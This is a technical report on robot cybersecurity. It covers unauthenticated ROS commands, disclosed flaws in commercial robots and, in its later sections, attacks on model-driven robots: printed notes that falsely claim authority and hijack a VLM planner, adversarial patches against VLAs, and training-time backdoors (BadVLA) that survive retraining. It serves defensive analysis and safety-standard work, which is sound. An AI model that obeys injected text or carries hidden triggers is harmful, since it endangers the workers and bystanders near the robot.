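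| Universal Robots settings, 2017 | Part 1, 5.1.16 and 5.3.5 (safety settings) | The settings already had a checksum, and the attack left it unchanged |
| Robot programs, 2020 | Part 2, 5.2.16 (cybersecurity of the complete cell) | The integrator has to find flaws in its own program |
| PolyScope 5, 2026 | Part 1, 5.1.16, for arms made since February 2025 | An assessment at the design stage can miss an unknown flaw |
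| MiR-100 safety computer | None | The standard does not cover the hazards of a driving base |
| Triton | None | Process plants come under IEC 61511 |

Clause 5.1.16 is relevant to every case involving a robot arm's own controller, and a thorough threat assessment might well have found the weak logins. But the measures Hartmann and colleagues list for it mostly protect the connections into the robot. IOActive's attack succeeded because the main computer, once compromised, could rewrite the safety settings. A manufacturer could secure every outside connection under clause 5.1.16 and still leave the safety settings exposed to a compromised main computer, unless its assessment assumed that an attacker had already taken over that computer.

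## Unauthorised commands over ROS, wireless links and cloud accounts

The researchers who changed safety limits on robot arms first had to break into the controller. Other robots are easier to attack because their software carries out any correctly formed command it receives. In the packing cell, the program that moves the arm acts on messages from the planner. If it doesn't check who sent a message, anyone on the same network can send one that makes the arm pick up the blue jar.

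Two checks can prevent unauthorised commands. Authentication establishes who sent a command, for example with a password or a secret key. Authorisation establishes whether that sender may give that command to that robot. The packing cell needs both, because its label printer could pass authentication even though it should not be allowed to move the arm. Researchers have taken over some robots that did not authenticate anyone, and others that authenticated the user but did not check whether that user was authorised to access the robot.

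### Messages in ROS 1

The first generation of ROS performs neither check. To get pictures, the planner queries the ROS master for the node that publishes them, receives the camera node's network address and connects to it directly. Commands to the arm work the same way, with the arm's node as the subscriber. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) explains that the master trusts every node that connects to it. A stranger's laptop can therefore publish arm commands, and the arm's node cannot distinguish it from the planner.

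The designers of ROS deliberately left security out because they had no clear picture of the threats and were not security experts. That was defensible for a research tool on a closed laboratory network, but companies later built products on ROS. Alias Robotics' *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) reports that MiR's mobile robots exposed their internal ROS network on every connection, including poorly secured Wi-Fi and open wired ports, so anyone who joined the network could control the robot.

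The MiR-100 is also the robot whose safety computer still had its default password, which makes an intruder's access to ROS more dangerous. An intruder with access to ROS alone could drive the robot around, but the safety computer should still have cut power to the wheels when a person was in the way. If the intruder also had access to the safety computer, they could remove that protection.

### The internet scan

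DeMarinis and colleagues scanned every public IPv4 address, about 3.7 billion of them, three times between December 2017 and January 2018 to count the ROS masters open to the whole internet. They looked for machines that answered on the port a ROS master normally uses, then discarded those running something else. They read little more than the names of topics and settings from the remaining machines, because a command to an unknown robot could have hurt somebody.

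| What the machine seemed to be running | First scan | Second scan | Third scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot, with both sensors and moving parts | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| A simulation | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| Moving parts only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A ROS master with nothing connected | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Something else or unclear | 25 | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 144 | 122 | 102 |

The machines were in 28 countries, and over 70% were on university and research networks. Forty-one appeared in all three scans and 48 in two, so there were roughly 240 different machines if the researchers matched them correctly. The classification is approximate because it relies on topic names. A topic called "gripper" suggests that the robot has a gripper but doesn't prove that one was connected.

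The scans probably missed many robots too. Most of these machines came online for hours or days at a time, and a scan could not detect a robot that was off when it reached that robot's address. The scans also excluded robots that an intruder could reach only from inside a university or factory network.

Two of the exposed robots belonged to the researchers. One, a two-armed research robot called Baxter, had been open to the internet for several months. The team had set its router to allow remote commands for a project and forgot to change it back. Testing it from outside, they found they could send joint positions and change the settings that control how each joint corrects itself, which could have made the arm swing unexpectedly. The router happened to block the camera images, so an intruder would have had to move the arm without seeing it.

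They also tested Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington, with its operators' consent. The lab had put it online for an important demonstration. From another university, the researchers watched through its camera at 1.5 frames per second, made it speak and moved its neck. Moving the neck was unlikely to injure anyone unless their fingers were in the joint. But DeMarinis and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the camera images to choose a dangerous moment to move the robot, whereas the timing of a random fault is a matter of chance.

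ROS did block the researchers' first attempt to move the neck, because they lacked the description of its message format, which the lab had not published. To catch mismatched software, ROS compares checksums of the descriptions held by each side and refuses a request if they differ. The researchers asked for the file, received it, and moved the neck. Many robots use standard message formats and so lack even this obstacle.

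The study found no sign that anyone else was looking for robots this way. The team set up a machine to record such attempts and it received only their own, although they call this far from conclusive. They recommended firewalls and virtual private networks, which limit who can reach the robot. These remain the main defence for ROS 1, because support for its last release ended in May 2025 and nobody is likely to add authentication now. However, the robot still accepts commands from anyone who gets past the firewall.

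### What ROS 2 adds

ROS 2 passes its messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), an industrial standard for exchanging data between programs. An optional extension, DDS Security, can perform both checks. The robot's owner runs a certificate authority, which issues each participant a certificate proving its identity and signs a list of the topics it may publish or receive. Messages can also carry a cryptographic code that a forger can't produce without the key. The SROS2 tools generate the keys, certificates and lists for ROS programs.

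In the packing cell, the list would let the planner publish arm commands and the label printer receive only labels. This would solve the problem of forged messages, which a plain checksum doesn't. However, security is off by default, and one setting lets nodes without certificates run unprotected. Somebody also has to keep the lists up to date. If a developer adds a second camera without updating the list, its pictures won't arrive, and the developer may well switch security off to see whether that helps.

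*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines the design using formal verification, which mathematically checks every state a model of the system can reach. It identifies four weaknesses that could let an attacker gain permissions the owner had not granted or collect information about the system. Withdrawing a permission is especially awkward in designs of this kind, because a signed list stays valid until it expires and issuing a stricter one does not by itself cancel the old copy.

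Three later vulnerability records, CVE-2023-24010 to 24012, describe DDS products that incorrectly checked the signature on the permission list, so someone with a valid certificate could grant themselves further permissions. Developers are also still debating how to divide permissions. In September 2026, developers on the forum of Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, discussed whether permission to run robot software should be separate from permission to install it.

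These weaknesses in DDS Security are a smaller problem than robots running without it. Almost all of the attacks require some existing access to the system, such as a certificate, but a robot without DDS Security is open to anyone on its network.

The Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, also uses DDS. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) reports that he and a colleague could take complete control of its computer over the network, without logging in, when it ran software version 1.1.7. On the later version 1.1.11, they did so through the owner's phone app. In both cases, the owner's handheld controller could then start the intruders' program, which made the intrusion last.

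### Aethon's hospital robots

Robot fleets usually take commands from a server, so anyone who controls the server can control the robots. Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and linen around hospitals and can call lifts and open doors. In 2022 the hospital security company Cynerio reported five flaws, which it named JekyllBot:5, in the server that directs them. The most severe, rated 9.8 out of 10, let anyone who could reach the server over a network take control of the robots without logging in. Other flaws exposed stored passwords or let an outsider create an administrator's account.

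An intruder could have driven the robots, looked through their cameras or kept medicines from reaching a ward. Limits on speed and force would not prevent the loss of medicines, because it involves no collision. Aethon fixed the flaws with version 24 of the server software. The flaws were in one central program, so a hospital could protect all its robots by updating it, but until then one intruder could have commanded them all.

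### Unitree's shared key and its cloud service

The first big Unitree disclosure, in September 2025, involved robots that did check for a key. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, the flaw affected the wireless setup of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, and every affected unit used the same built-in key. Anyone could extract the key from one robot and use it to send messages that the others would accept. An attacker in wireless range could control a robot's movements, listen through its microphones, disable it permanently or go on to attack other robots nearby.

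IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July and that they then decided to publish. One of them, Makris, wondered whether such flaws were deliberate or came from sloppy development, and considered both "equally bad". On 29 September the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them, but owners could not tell from this whether a particular robot was safe.

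In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two more flaws, in the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid that Unitree sells for research and education. Either flaw gave an attacker complete control of the computer that runs the robot's walking. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) reports that an attacker can exploit CVE-2026-76639 through a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi, and CVE-2026-76640 through Bluetooth combined with Unitree's cloud service.

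Each Unitree G1 EDU robot had its own key, which was a clear improvement on 2025. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the cloud service authenticated users without checking what they were authorised to access, so anybody with a valid Unitree account could get a robot's key, whether or not that account owned the robot.

Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Because the check runs in the cloud, it protected every robot at once without any action by the owners. It does not revoke keys the service had already issued, and The Hacker News notes that anyone with such a key could still use the Bluetooth route. Closing that route requires new software on the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is supposed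 to block it, but that Laflamme had not tested this.

Laflamme's title refers to "any" G1, but The Hacker News points out that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws outside the EDU. He also said the attack could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this on two robots in one room, and the cloud repair stops that particular demonstration. The danger to bystanders from a takeover depends on whether anything independent of the computer that controls walking can stop the motors.

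The cloud connection also carries data out of the robot. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids*, published in 2025, warned that Unitree's humanoids could be used for espionage and could also cause physical harm.

Like Unitree, SharkNinja skipped the authorisation check. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher found that each Shark robot vacuum had a genuine certificate for the cloud, but that one vacuum's certificate could also be used to command others in the same region. He took control of a second vacuum that he had bought for the test. He also saw about 674,000 vacuums on the network that responded in a way associated with the command feature, so a single mistake in a cloud account can affect many robots. Nobody has shown that criminals used the flaw, and SharkNinja had fixed it in its cloud by July 2026.

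### The Vision 60

Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. ISO 10218 and the EU's Machinery Regulation exclude military robots. In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, in which it describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls the robot and rates all three as high severity.

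The most serious flaw is a missing login. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop. The Wi-Fi's own protection was the only barrier. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026) describes how an attacker could join an operator's active session, see the video and control some functions without the operator noticing.

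The third flaw is that messages carry no cryptographic proof of their origin. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator, send commands instead and prevent the operator "from regaining control of the device" (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-12991*, 2026). This is particularly serious on a remotely operated robot, because the safety of people nearby often depends partly on the operator's judgement. A factory arm has a scanner and a safety controller to protect them.

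INCIBE had already published an advisory with the same title in October 2025, covering three flaws in an earlier version of the robot's software, one of them critical. Two of the researchers worked on both sets of flaws. A buyer might reasonably conclude that the first set did not lead to a thorough review. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that, as of early December 2026, INCIBE still listed no solution for the July flaws.

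### How common such flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It collects published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

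The database lists 255 weaknesses specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. That leaves 128 without a confirmed fix, and at least 40 of those must be among the 167 that an attacker could exploit over a network.

The group also judged that 81 of the robot records (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, but stresses that these ratings are its own analysis and not proven attacks. This caution is justified because few researchers test whether a flaw can hurt anyone. In the related field of drones, *CPExploiter*, by Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues, found that 76.3% of cyberattack studies stopped at finding and confirming the flaw, without testing its physical effects.

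These percentages count published flaws, not robots, so a flaw in a rare laboratory machine counts as much as one in a popular vacuum cleaner. Researchers also tend to look for remote attacks, which are more dramatic and don't require dismantling anything. A missing record of a fix may mean only that the manufacturer never announced one. The security company VicOne helped build the database and sells protection for robots, though its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the group "vendor-neutral".

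The number of records also depends on how hard people look for flaws. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier collection, started by Alias Robotics, when robot security was still a small field. By March 2026, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) had reported 38 flaws in three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. That is equal to about a seventh of the number of robot records in the new database.

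They found these flaws with the help of AI tools, and they argue that such tools now automate work that used to require deep knowledge of ROS and robot systems. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops one of the tools, so they have an interest in the claim. It still seems right, given how quickly AI has improved at finding flaws in other software. It also affects assessments under IEC 62443 and the draft of EN 50742, since both take the attacker's skill into account. A manufacturer that assumed in 2024 that only a few specialists could attack its robot would need to repeat its assessment.

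### Why a forged command is not a fault

Suppose someone on the packing company's network sends the arm an order to put the blue jar in carton 3, in a message identical to one from the planner. The arm's node reads it correctly, the controller plans the path and the joints follow it. The safety controller's two channels agree, the speed stays below the limit and nobody is too close. In functional-safety terms nothing has failed, because every part has done what its designers required.

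The usual defences therefore have nothing to detect. Diagnostics check for parts that disagree or stop responding. The PFH of the speed limit is unchanged, since the speed limit still works. The countermeasures against masked messages would let the order through, because they are designed to catch errors, not forgeries. The records may also look normal, because they show a valid order and an arm that carried it out.

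Leaving out authentication can fairly be called a design mistake, and the result a systematic failure, since the functional safety standards cover mistakes in a specification. But their methods concentrate on the safety functions, and moving a jar is not one. The risk assessment would reveal the mistake only if someone asked what would happen if the wrong person gave the orders. That question could come up in the threat assessment in ISO 10218-1:2025.

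Who sends a command matters less for safety when something else limits what the robot can do. If its safety settings are correct, the packing cell should stop when a stranger sends it false positions, as Maggi and Pogliani's arm did. Such settings give weaker protection with a robot dog on a public street, and they don't prevent a harmful choice of task, such as packing drain cleaner with baby food.

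### What authentication can and cannot repair

The published cases call for different repairs, depending on what the robot or its server failed to establish.

| Case | What was missing | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| ROS 1 | Any check of the sender | A firewall or private network around the robot |
| Aethon TUG server | A login for the connection that controls the robots | A software update on the server |
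| Unitree robots, 2025 | Proof of which sender held the shared key | A separate key for each robot |
| G1 EDU cloud service, 2026 | A check that the account owned the robot | An ownership check, plus new robot software |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | A limit on which vacuums a certificate could command | Narrower permissions in the cloud |
| Vision 60, 2026 | A login, and proof of where messages came from | A login and cryptographic protection of messages |

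The packing cell would be safer if each program had its own key and only the permissions it needs. The company would also want to keep the arm's network separate from the office network, because a certificate can't prevent an attack on a flaw in the software that checks certificates. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* advises owners to plan for taking an entire fleet offline. Such a plan would have been useful to owners of the Vision 60, who have gone months without a fix.

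Authentication can't prevent someone from blocking messages. The attack that cuts off the Vision 60's operator forges commands and selectively blocks the operator's own. Cryptography would defeat the forgery, but a jammed radio link delivers no messages, signed or unsigned. The designers still have to decide what the robot should do when the commands stop.

Authentication also doesn't help when the attacker controls an authorised sender. If an intruder takes over the computer that runs the planner, its messages to the arm will carry the planner's genuine certificate. In the Go2 attack, the intruders changed what a command from the owner's own handheld controller did, so the owner could start the intruders' program by sending it.

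Authentication can also create problems. An expired certificate stops messages, so the packing cell might halt during normal operation if the company tracks its certificates badly. Keys also have to be changed when a technician leaves or the company sells the robot. The Unitree cloud service shows how much depends on who stores the keys.

A robot that takes its plans from a model depends on more messages than one running a fixed program. An attacker who can't publish commands to the arm might still publish a false image or description of what is on the table, and the planner would then issue the harmful command itself with a valid signature. Protecting only the command topic would not prevent this. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, reviewed 58 records of attacks on model-driven robots and found relatively little work on the software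 and networks that connect the robots' parts. They caution that such counts measure researchers' attention, not danger.

Most of the attacks in their survey enter through what the robot perceives or through the interface that turns the model's output into actions. According to the survey, an attacker may not need to touch a ROS node or motor controller, because manipulating information that the model trusts can be enough. DDS Security can confirm that an image came from the camera, but it can't determine whether the planner should follow instructions written on a carton in that image.

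## Attacks through language and images on model-driven robots

An attacker can carry out physical prompt injection without access to the packing cell's network, because the robot's camera picks up the misleading text. The planner may then follow words on a carton as though they came from the packing company.

Ordinary software is less exposed to this because it separates instructions from data. The fixed program could read a barcode and look up the product, but the barcode couldn't add a step to the program unless it had a flaw. A VLM has no such separation, and produces its plan from the company's standing instructions, the order and the picture together.

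The company can't have the planner ignore all writing, because some of it is useful, such as "this way up" on a carton. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *CHAI* about self-driving cars, which have to cope with road workers holding up signs. Liu and colleagues describe the underlying problem as one of authority, in which designers have to decide what a piece of text may change as well as what it means. "This way up" may change how the arm sets down a carton, but it shouldn't change which products go together.

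### Where untrusted content enters the loop

Liu and colleagues write the control loop of a model-driven robot as a chain:

(*u*, *m*, *o*) → *s* → *h* → *p* → *a* → *r* → *x*

In the packing cell, *u* is the order, *m* is whatever the planner has stored or looked up, and *o* is the camera picture. The software uses these to build a description of the table, *s*. The model's internal reasoning, *h*, leads to a plan, *p*, which leads to a call to one of the fixed skills, *a*. The arm moves to a new position, *r*, which changes what is on the table, *x*. The next picture shows the changed table, and the loop starts again. A VLA may go from picture to movement without producing a separate *s*, *h* or *p* that anyone could inspect.

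The survey classifies each attack by the first point in the system that the attacker can directly corrupt. It then records the method, the path through the rest of the loop and the final effect. For the carton, the entry point is the robot's surroundings, the method is physical prompt injection, the path runs through the plan and the skill call, and the effect is a dangerous mixture of products. The survey distinguishes twelve entry points and counts how many of its 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to 15 August 2026, concern each one.

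| Entry point | Example in the packing cell | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, model files and their suppliers | A downloaded model with hidden behaviour | 16 | 12 |
| The user's instructions | A malicious order | 15 | 8 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | A false entry in the planner's notes on earlier shifts | 2 | 2 |
| Text and objects with meaning in the surroundings | Writing on a carton | 10 | 5 |
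| Cameras and other sensors | A printed pattern that disrupts image recognition | 29 | 20 |
| The description of the world | A false report that carton 3 is empty | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | Altered reasoning between picture and plan | 12 | 10 |
| Plans and goals | A changed packing sequence | 17 | 22 |
| Actions, code and skills | A changed carton number in a skill call | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and cloud services | A forged ROS message | 6 | 2 |
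| Other robots | A false message from a second arm | 4 | 4 |
| Execution and availability | Direct interference that freezes the arm | 5 | 18 |

One record can count in several rows. Attacks cluster at the sensors and the actions, each of which appears in half of the attack records. Defences cluster even more strongly at the actions, the last stage before the arm moves. The count for attacks on actions is high partly because the labels also cover stages that an attack only passes through. For example, one attack planted during training also counts under sensors and actions.

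Researchers often study visual attacks on VLAs, partly because existing benchmarks make them easy to measure. This is one reason Liu and colleagues don't treat the counts as a measure of risk. Attacks on memory appear in only two records, but they could matter a great deal, because if the planner stores the words from a carton in its notes, it may retrieve them weeks after the carton has gone. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) also lists transcribed speech, web pages and other agents among the channels that can carry an attacker's instructions to a robot's model.

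Gong and colleagues use a coarser classification with four layers: the model, the robot around it, the services that support it, and the governance of its use. They assign each of the 96 papers they survey to the layer where the risk begins. They place misleading signs in the model layer, among visual attacks, whereas Liu and colleagues place them in the surroundings. The company that trained the model would be expected to act under either classification, but under Liu and colleagues' classification, so would whoever controls what comes into the robot's view.

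Jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get past a model's refusals, have also produced harmful behaviour in real robots, including Unitree's Go2 robot dog. A jailbreaker already has a way to give the robot instructions, unlike someone who attacks it by writing on a carton.

### Printed notes and a sorting task

The most systematic test of such writing is *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026). The task, much like the packing cell's, was to pick up plastic fruit and vegetables and sort them into three coloured baskets. The planner was a VLM, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. It received a photograph of the table and a command, and returned the item to pick up, the basket to put it in, a list of steps and a short explanation.

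The researchers printed 20 misleading notes and one harmless note, and photographed each in three arrangements of the table. They also worded the command in three ways. They ran every combination ten times on each model, for 5,670 trials in total. On each model, 1,800 of the trials used a misleading note. An attack counted as successful only if the plan matched what that note was meant to achieve, so a random mistake would usually not count. The table averages the results over the three commands.

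| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General label for a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| False claim of authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All misleading notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Harmless note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless note caused none of these errors, so text in the picture was not enough by itself to cause them. Notes presented as labels never worked, while notes presented as coming from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure usually worked on two of the three models. This is awkward for factories, where people want robots to heed genuine safety notices.

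Attacks succeeded more often when commands were more detailed. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 21.3% of trials when the command named only the destination and in 41.2% when it gave the full sorting rule. For GPT-4o, the rates were 19.2% and 31.8%. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the command contained a rule to replace. A packing company that responds to a mistake by writing longer standing instructions could therefore make the planner easier to mislead.

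In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This lets one split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of trials that mention the note × share of those in which the attack succeeds

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%. For Gemini it is 0.521 × 0.564, or about 29%, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207, or about 5%. Qwen's explanations mentioned the note least often, and its plans followed a mentioned note least often. The formula has to hold when nearly every success includes a mention, so the match is not separate evidence about how the models work. The note may also have influenced a plan even if the explanation leaves it out.

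The average rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker would not choose among the 20 notes at random. The most effective note succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models, and several notes succeeded every time under some conditions. One note always worked on Gemini with two of the commands but never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen, so an attacker who knows which model the robot uses can choose a note that suits it.

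The results are also less precise than the number of trials suggests, because the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten trials with the same picture and command are mostly repeats. Each model was tested on 180 different combinations of note, arrangement and command. All three models are older than the leading models of late 2026, and the gap between Qwen and the other two shows how much the choice of model matters.

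The study has no real-robot results. A robot arm stood at the table, but the researchers gave the models only still photographs and scored their plans without running them on the arm. Liu and colleagues' survey nevertheless lists the study as tested on a real robot. The lack of a physical test may not matter much for the packing cell, because moving a jar to the wrong carton is an ordinary movement that the arm can certainly make within its safety limits. An instruction to make an unusual or violent movement would be less certain to work, because the fixed skills might not allow it or the safety controller might stop it.

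### Signs in front of a robotic vehicle

Burbano and colleagues came closer to a physical test. They put a second vehicle in the path of a small robotic vehicle, so the correct command was to stop. A VLM chose the command from the robotic vehicle's camera images. The attack used a printed sign to try to make the model choose to proceed. They had tuned the sign's wording and appearance in advance because a plain sign often fails.

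| | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| Sign, first arrangement | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Sign, second arrangement | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the model chose to proceed. They come from photographs taken under different lighting and from different positions, so they seem to count wrong commands, not collisions. The results for InternVL also varied widely. Still, the sign had to work through a real camera despite distortion and poor light, which can defeat an attack designed on a computer.

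In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision if the vehicle moved forward, but then gave the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe. Better obstacle recognition would not have fixed this, because the model had already recognised the obstacle.

The researchers ran a complete loop only in simulation, where a drone had to choose between two rooftops for an emergency landing. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign on it, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even as its height, its viewing angle and the lighting changed.

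The assumed attacker never touches the robot or its network. They do know the robot's task and standing instructions, and they can test signs on the same model beforehand. Such testing is plausible when the robot uses a rented model, because the attacker can rent it too. They could practise for weeks without doing anything the robot's owner could detect. The standing instructions may be harder to obtain, although companies sometimes publish or leak them.

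Whether such a command causes a collision depends on the rest of the robot. A factory transport robot with a separate laser scanner and safety computer should stop before it hits anything, whatever command the model sends. The drone has less protection because it has to land somewhere and the model selects the landing site.

### Images that mislead a VLA

An image can also mislead a model without words. Image-recognition networks are sensitive to patterns that people would ignore, and researchers can calculate a pattern that pushes a model's output in a chosen direction. When printed, the pattern may look like a colourful sticker. Liu and colleagues treat this as a different entry point from writing on a carton. The planner reads the writing correctly but gives it too much authority, whereas the pattern interferes with recognition itself.

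*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), by Wang, Han and colleagues, tested this on VLAs. They put a small patch in the camera's view, designed either to make the robot's movements deviate as far as possible from the correct ones or to steer its path. In simulated manipulation tasks, the patch reduced the success rate by up to 100%, so in the worst cases the robot never completed the task. Gong and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even a small patch can seriously reduce a VLA's performance in digital and physical settings.

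A robot can fail a task without endangering anyone. An arm fails whether it misses a jar or knocks it into somebody's lap. The success rate therefore shows that an attacker can disrupt the robot but gives little idea of how likely an injury is.

Errors in a VLA can build up, unlike errors in a photo-sorting program. If the patch shifts the gripper slightly, a camera mounted on the arm photographs the table from a slightly wrong angle, and the model bases the next movement on that picture. Liu and colleagues therefore point out that how much the image was changed is a poor guide to the danger. A safety controller that checks each movement separately may not detect a problem until the arm reaches one of its limits.

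The same movement also makes the attack harder to carry out. The patch has to keep working as the viewing angle, distance and lighting change, and while the arm or a carton partly covers it. Liu and colleagues consider real-world evidence for such attacks weaker than digital evidence, and Gong and colleagues say that visibility, placement and viewpoint limit the attacks' practical use. A packing cell makes the attack somewhat easier, because its lighting is constant and its camera points at the same table all day.

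### Backdoors planted in training

An attacker can use a note or a patch to mislead a model that was trained normally. An attacker who can interfere with the training can instead plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a particular trigger appears. *BadVLA* (2025) describes such an attack on VLAs. It assumes an attacker with full access to the model during training, such as a company that trains models for customers. Someone who publishes an altered version of an open model could be in a similar position.

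The researchers tested the attack on OpenVLA, an openly available model, in four sets of simulated manipulation tasks. The triggers were a patch added to the image and two everyday objects. An unaltered model completed at least 93% of the tasks whether or not a trigger was in view. The altered model completed 93% to 100% without a trigger. With one in view, it completed none in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task set, and 5% in the other two.

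A second VLA, SpatialVLA, gave similar results on three simpler tasks. The altered model succeeded 70% of the time on each task without the trigger and never with it. The unaltered model succeeded 80% of the time on one task and 70% on the other two, so a buyer comparing the models without the trigger would have seen no difference on those two tasks.

The attack works by changing how the model represents a scene internally. Before the change, its representations of the same scene with and without the trigger were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98 (1 means they point in the same direction). Afterwards the similarity was 0.21. The parts of the model that produce movements have not learned to use the altered representation, so the arm typically starts normally, then drifts off course and fails to grasp the object.

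If the packing company downloaded an altered model and retrained it on its own jars and cartons, the model would pack well and pass its tests but still contain the backdoor. When the researchers retrained altered models on clean data for new tasks, the attack's success on those tasks, by the paper's measure, still ranged from 71% to 100%.

Acceptance testing can't be expected to find a backdoor in the supplier's file, because the tests would include the trigger only by luck. A digital signature wouldn't help either, since it shows only that the file is the one the supplier sent. Under the measures in the draft of EN 50742, the file would pass the signature check at installation and every later integrity check.

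The attacker can make the task fail but can't choose what the arm does instead, and the researchers left such targeted attacks to future work. Their main experiments ran in simulation. If the safety controller is intact, a drifting arm should still stop at the edge of its permitted space. But the worker may be inside that space, so the worker's safety depends heavily on the limits on speed and force.

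### Whether this is a new kind of failure

Samarakoon and colleagues call physical prompt injection a "fundamentally new class of attack". For safety standards, it matters more whether it is also a new kind of failure, because the standards use different methods for different kinds of failure.

As with a forged command, every part of the robot works as built. In this attack the messages are also genuine, because the attacker has not sent the robot anything.

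But a systematic failure can also happen when every part works, and the published results largely fit that category. Some of the notes on the sorting table succeeded in every trial under the same conditions, and rearranging the table made little difference. One can also identify a design mistake, which is that the arm carries out plans from a planner that can't reliably tell orders from other text.

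The fit is worse for the remedy. An engineer who finds an ordinary software mistake can correct the faulty lines and show that the function now meets its specification, but a VLM has no such lines, and replacing it with another model may just change which notes work. To verify that the planner treats text correctly, the company would also need to define which text the planner should follow, which is hard to do for every carton a supplier might send.

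The car industry has a standard for something closer to this. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, meaning hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned. These hazards come from insufficiencies in a function's specification or performance, which cause harm when a triggering condition occurs. For example, an automatic braking system might fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume even though its camera and software work as designed. Under the standard, developers look for triggering conditions, improve the function or restrict its use, and test it in known and unknown scenarios.

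The terms of ISO 21448 describe a misled planner quite well. The insufficiency is that the model gives text too much authority, and the triggering condition is a carton with certain words on it. The vehicle experiment shows how close ordinary failures are to attacks. With no sign present, InternVL chose to proceed towards an obstacle in 17.4% of cases, which is the kind of weakness ISO 21448 is meant to reveal. The sign raised the rate to 54.3% or 42.1%, depending on the arrangement.

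However, ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats, and its reasoning depends partly on how often a triggering condition occurs. Pedestrians in strange costumes are rare, so a developer may be able to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. But an attacker can put the triggering condition in front of the camera every day. Ladkin's reprogrammed protection device raised the same difficulty. A planted backdoor fits the standard even less well, because someone created both the insufficiency and its triggering condition.

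The failure is a systematic one in the broad sense, and more precisely an insufficiency of the kind that ISO 21448 describes, so it is not really new. Unusually, though, an outsider can trigger it on purpose without breaking into anything. Liu and colleagues would call the result a safety failure caused by a security attack. It can end up outside the scope of every group of standards, because functional safety standards concentrate on the safety functions, ISO 21448 leaves out attackers, and the usual security measures protect access and messages that the attacker never touches.

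ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, which leaves a further gap for industrial robots. The closest equivalent in the robot standards is the clause on incorrect autonomous decisions in ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots and so does not apply to the packing cell. An integrator could use the method in ISO 21448, but no robot standard discussed here requires it.

The draft of EN 50742 would help only if the manufacturer treated the choice of product as a safety function, which it normally isn't. In that case, the attack potential should be high, because someone who prints carton labels for a supplier needs no hacking skills and has an opportunity with every delivery.

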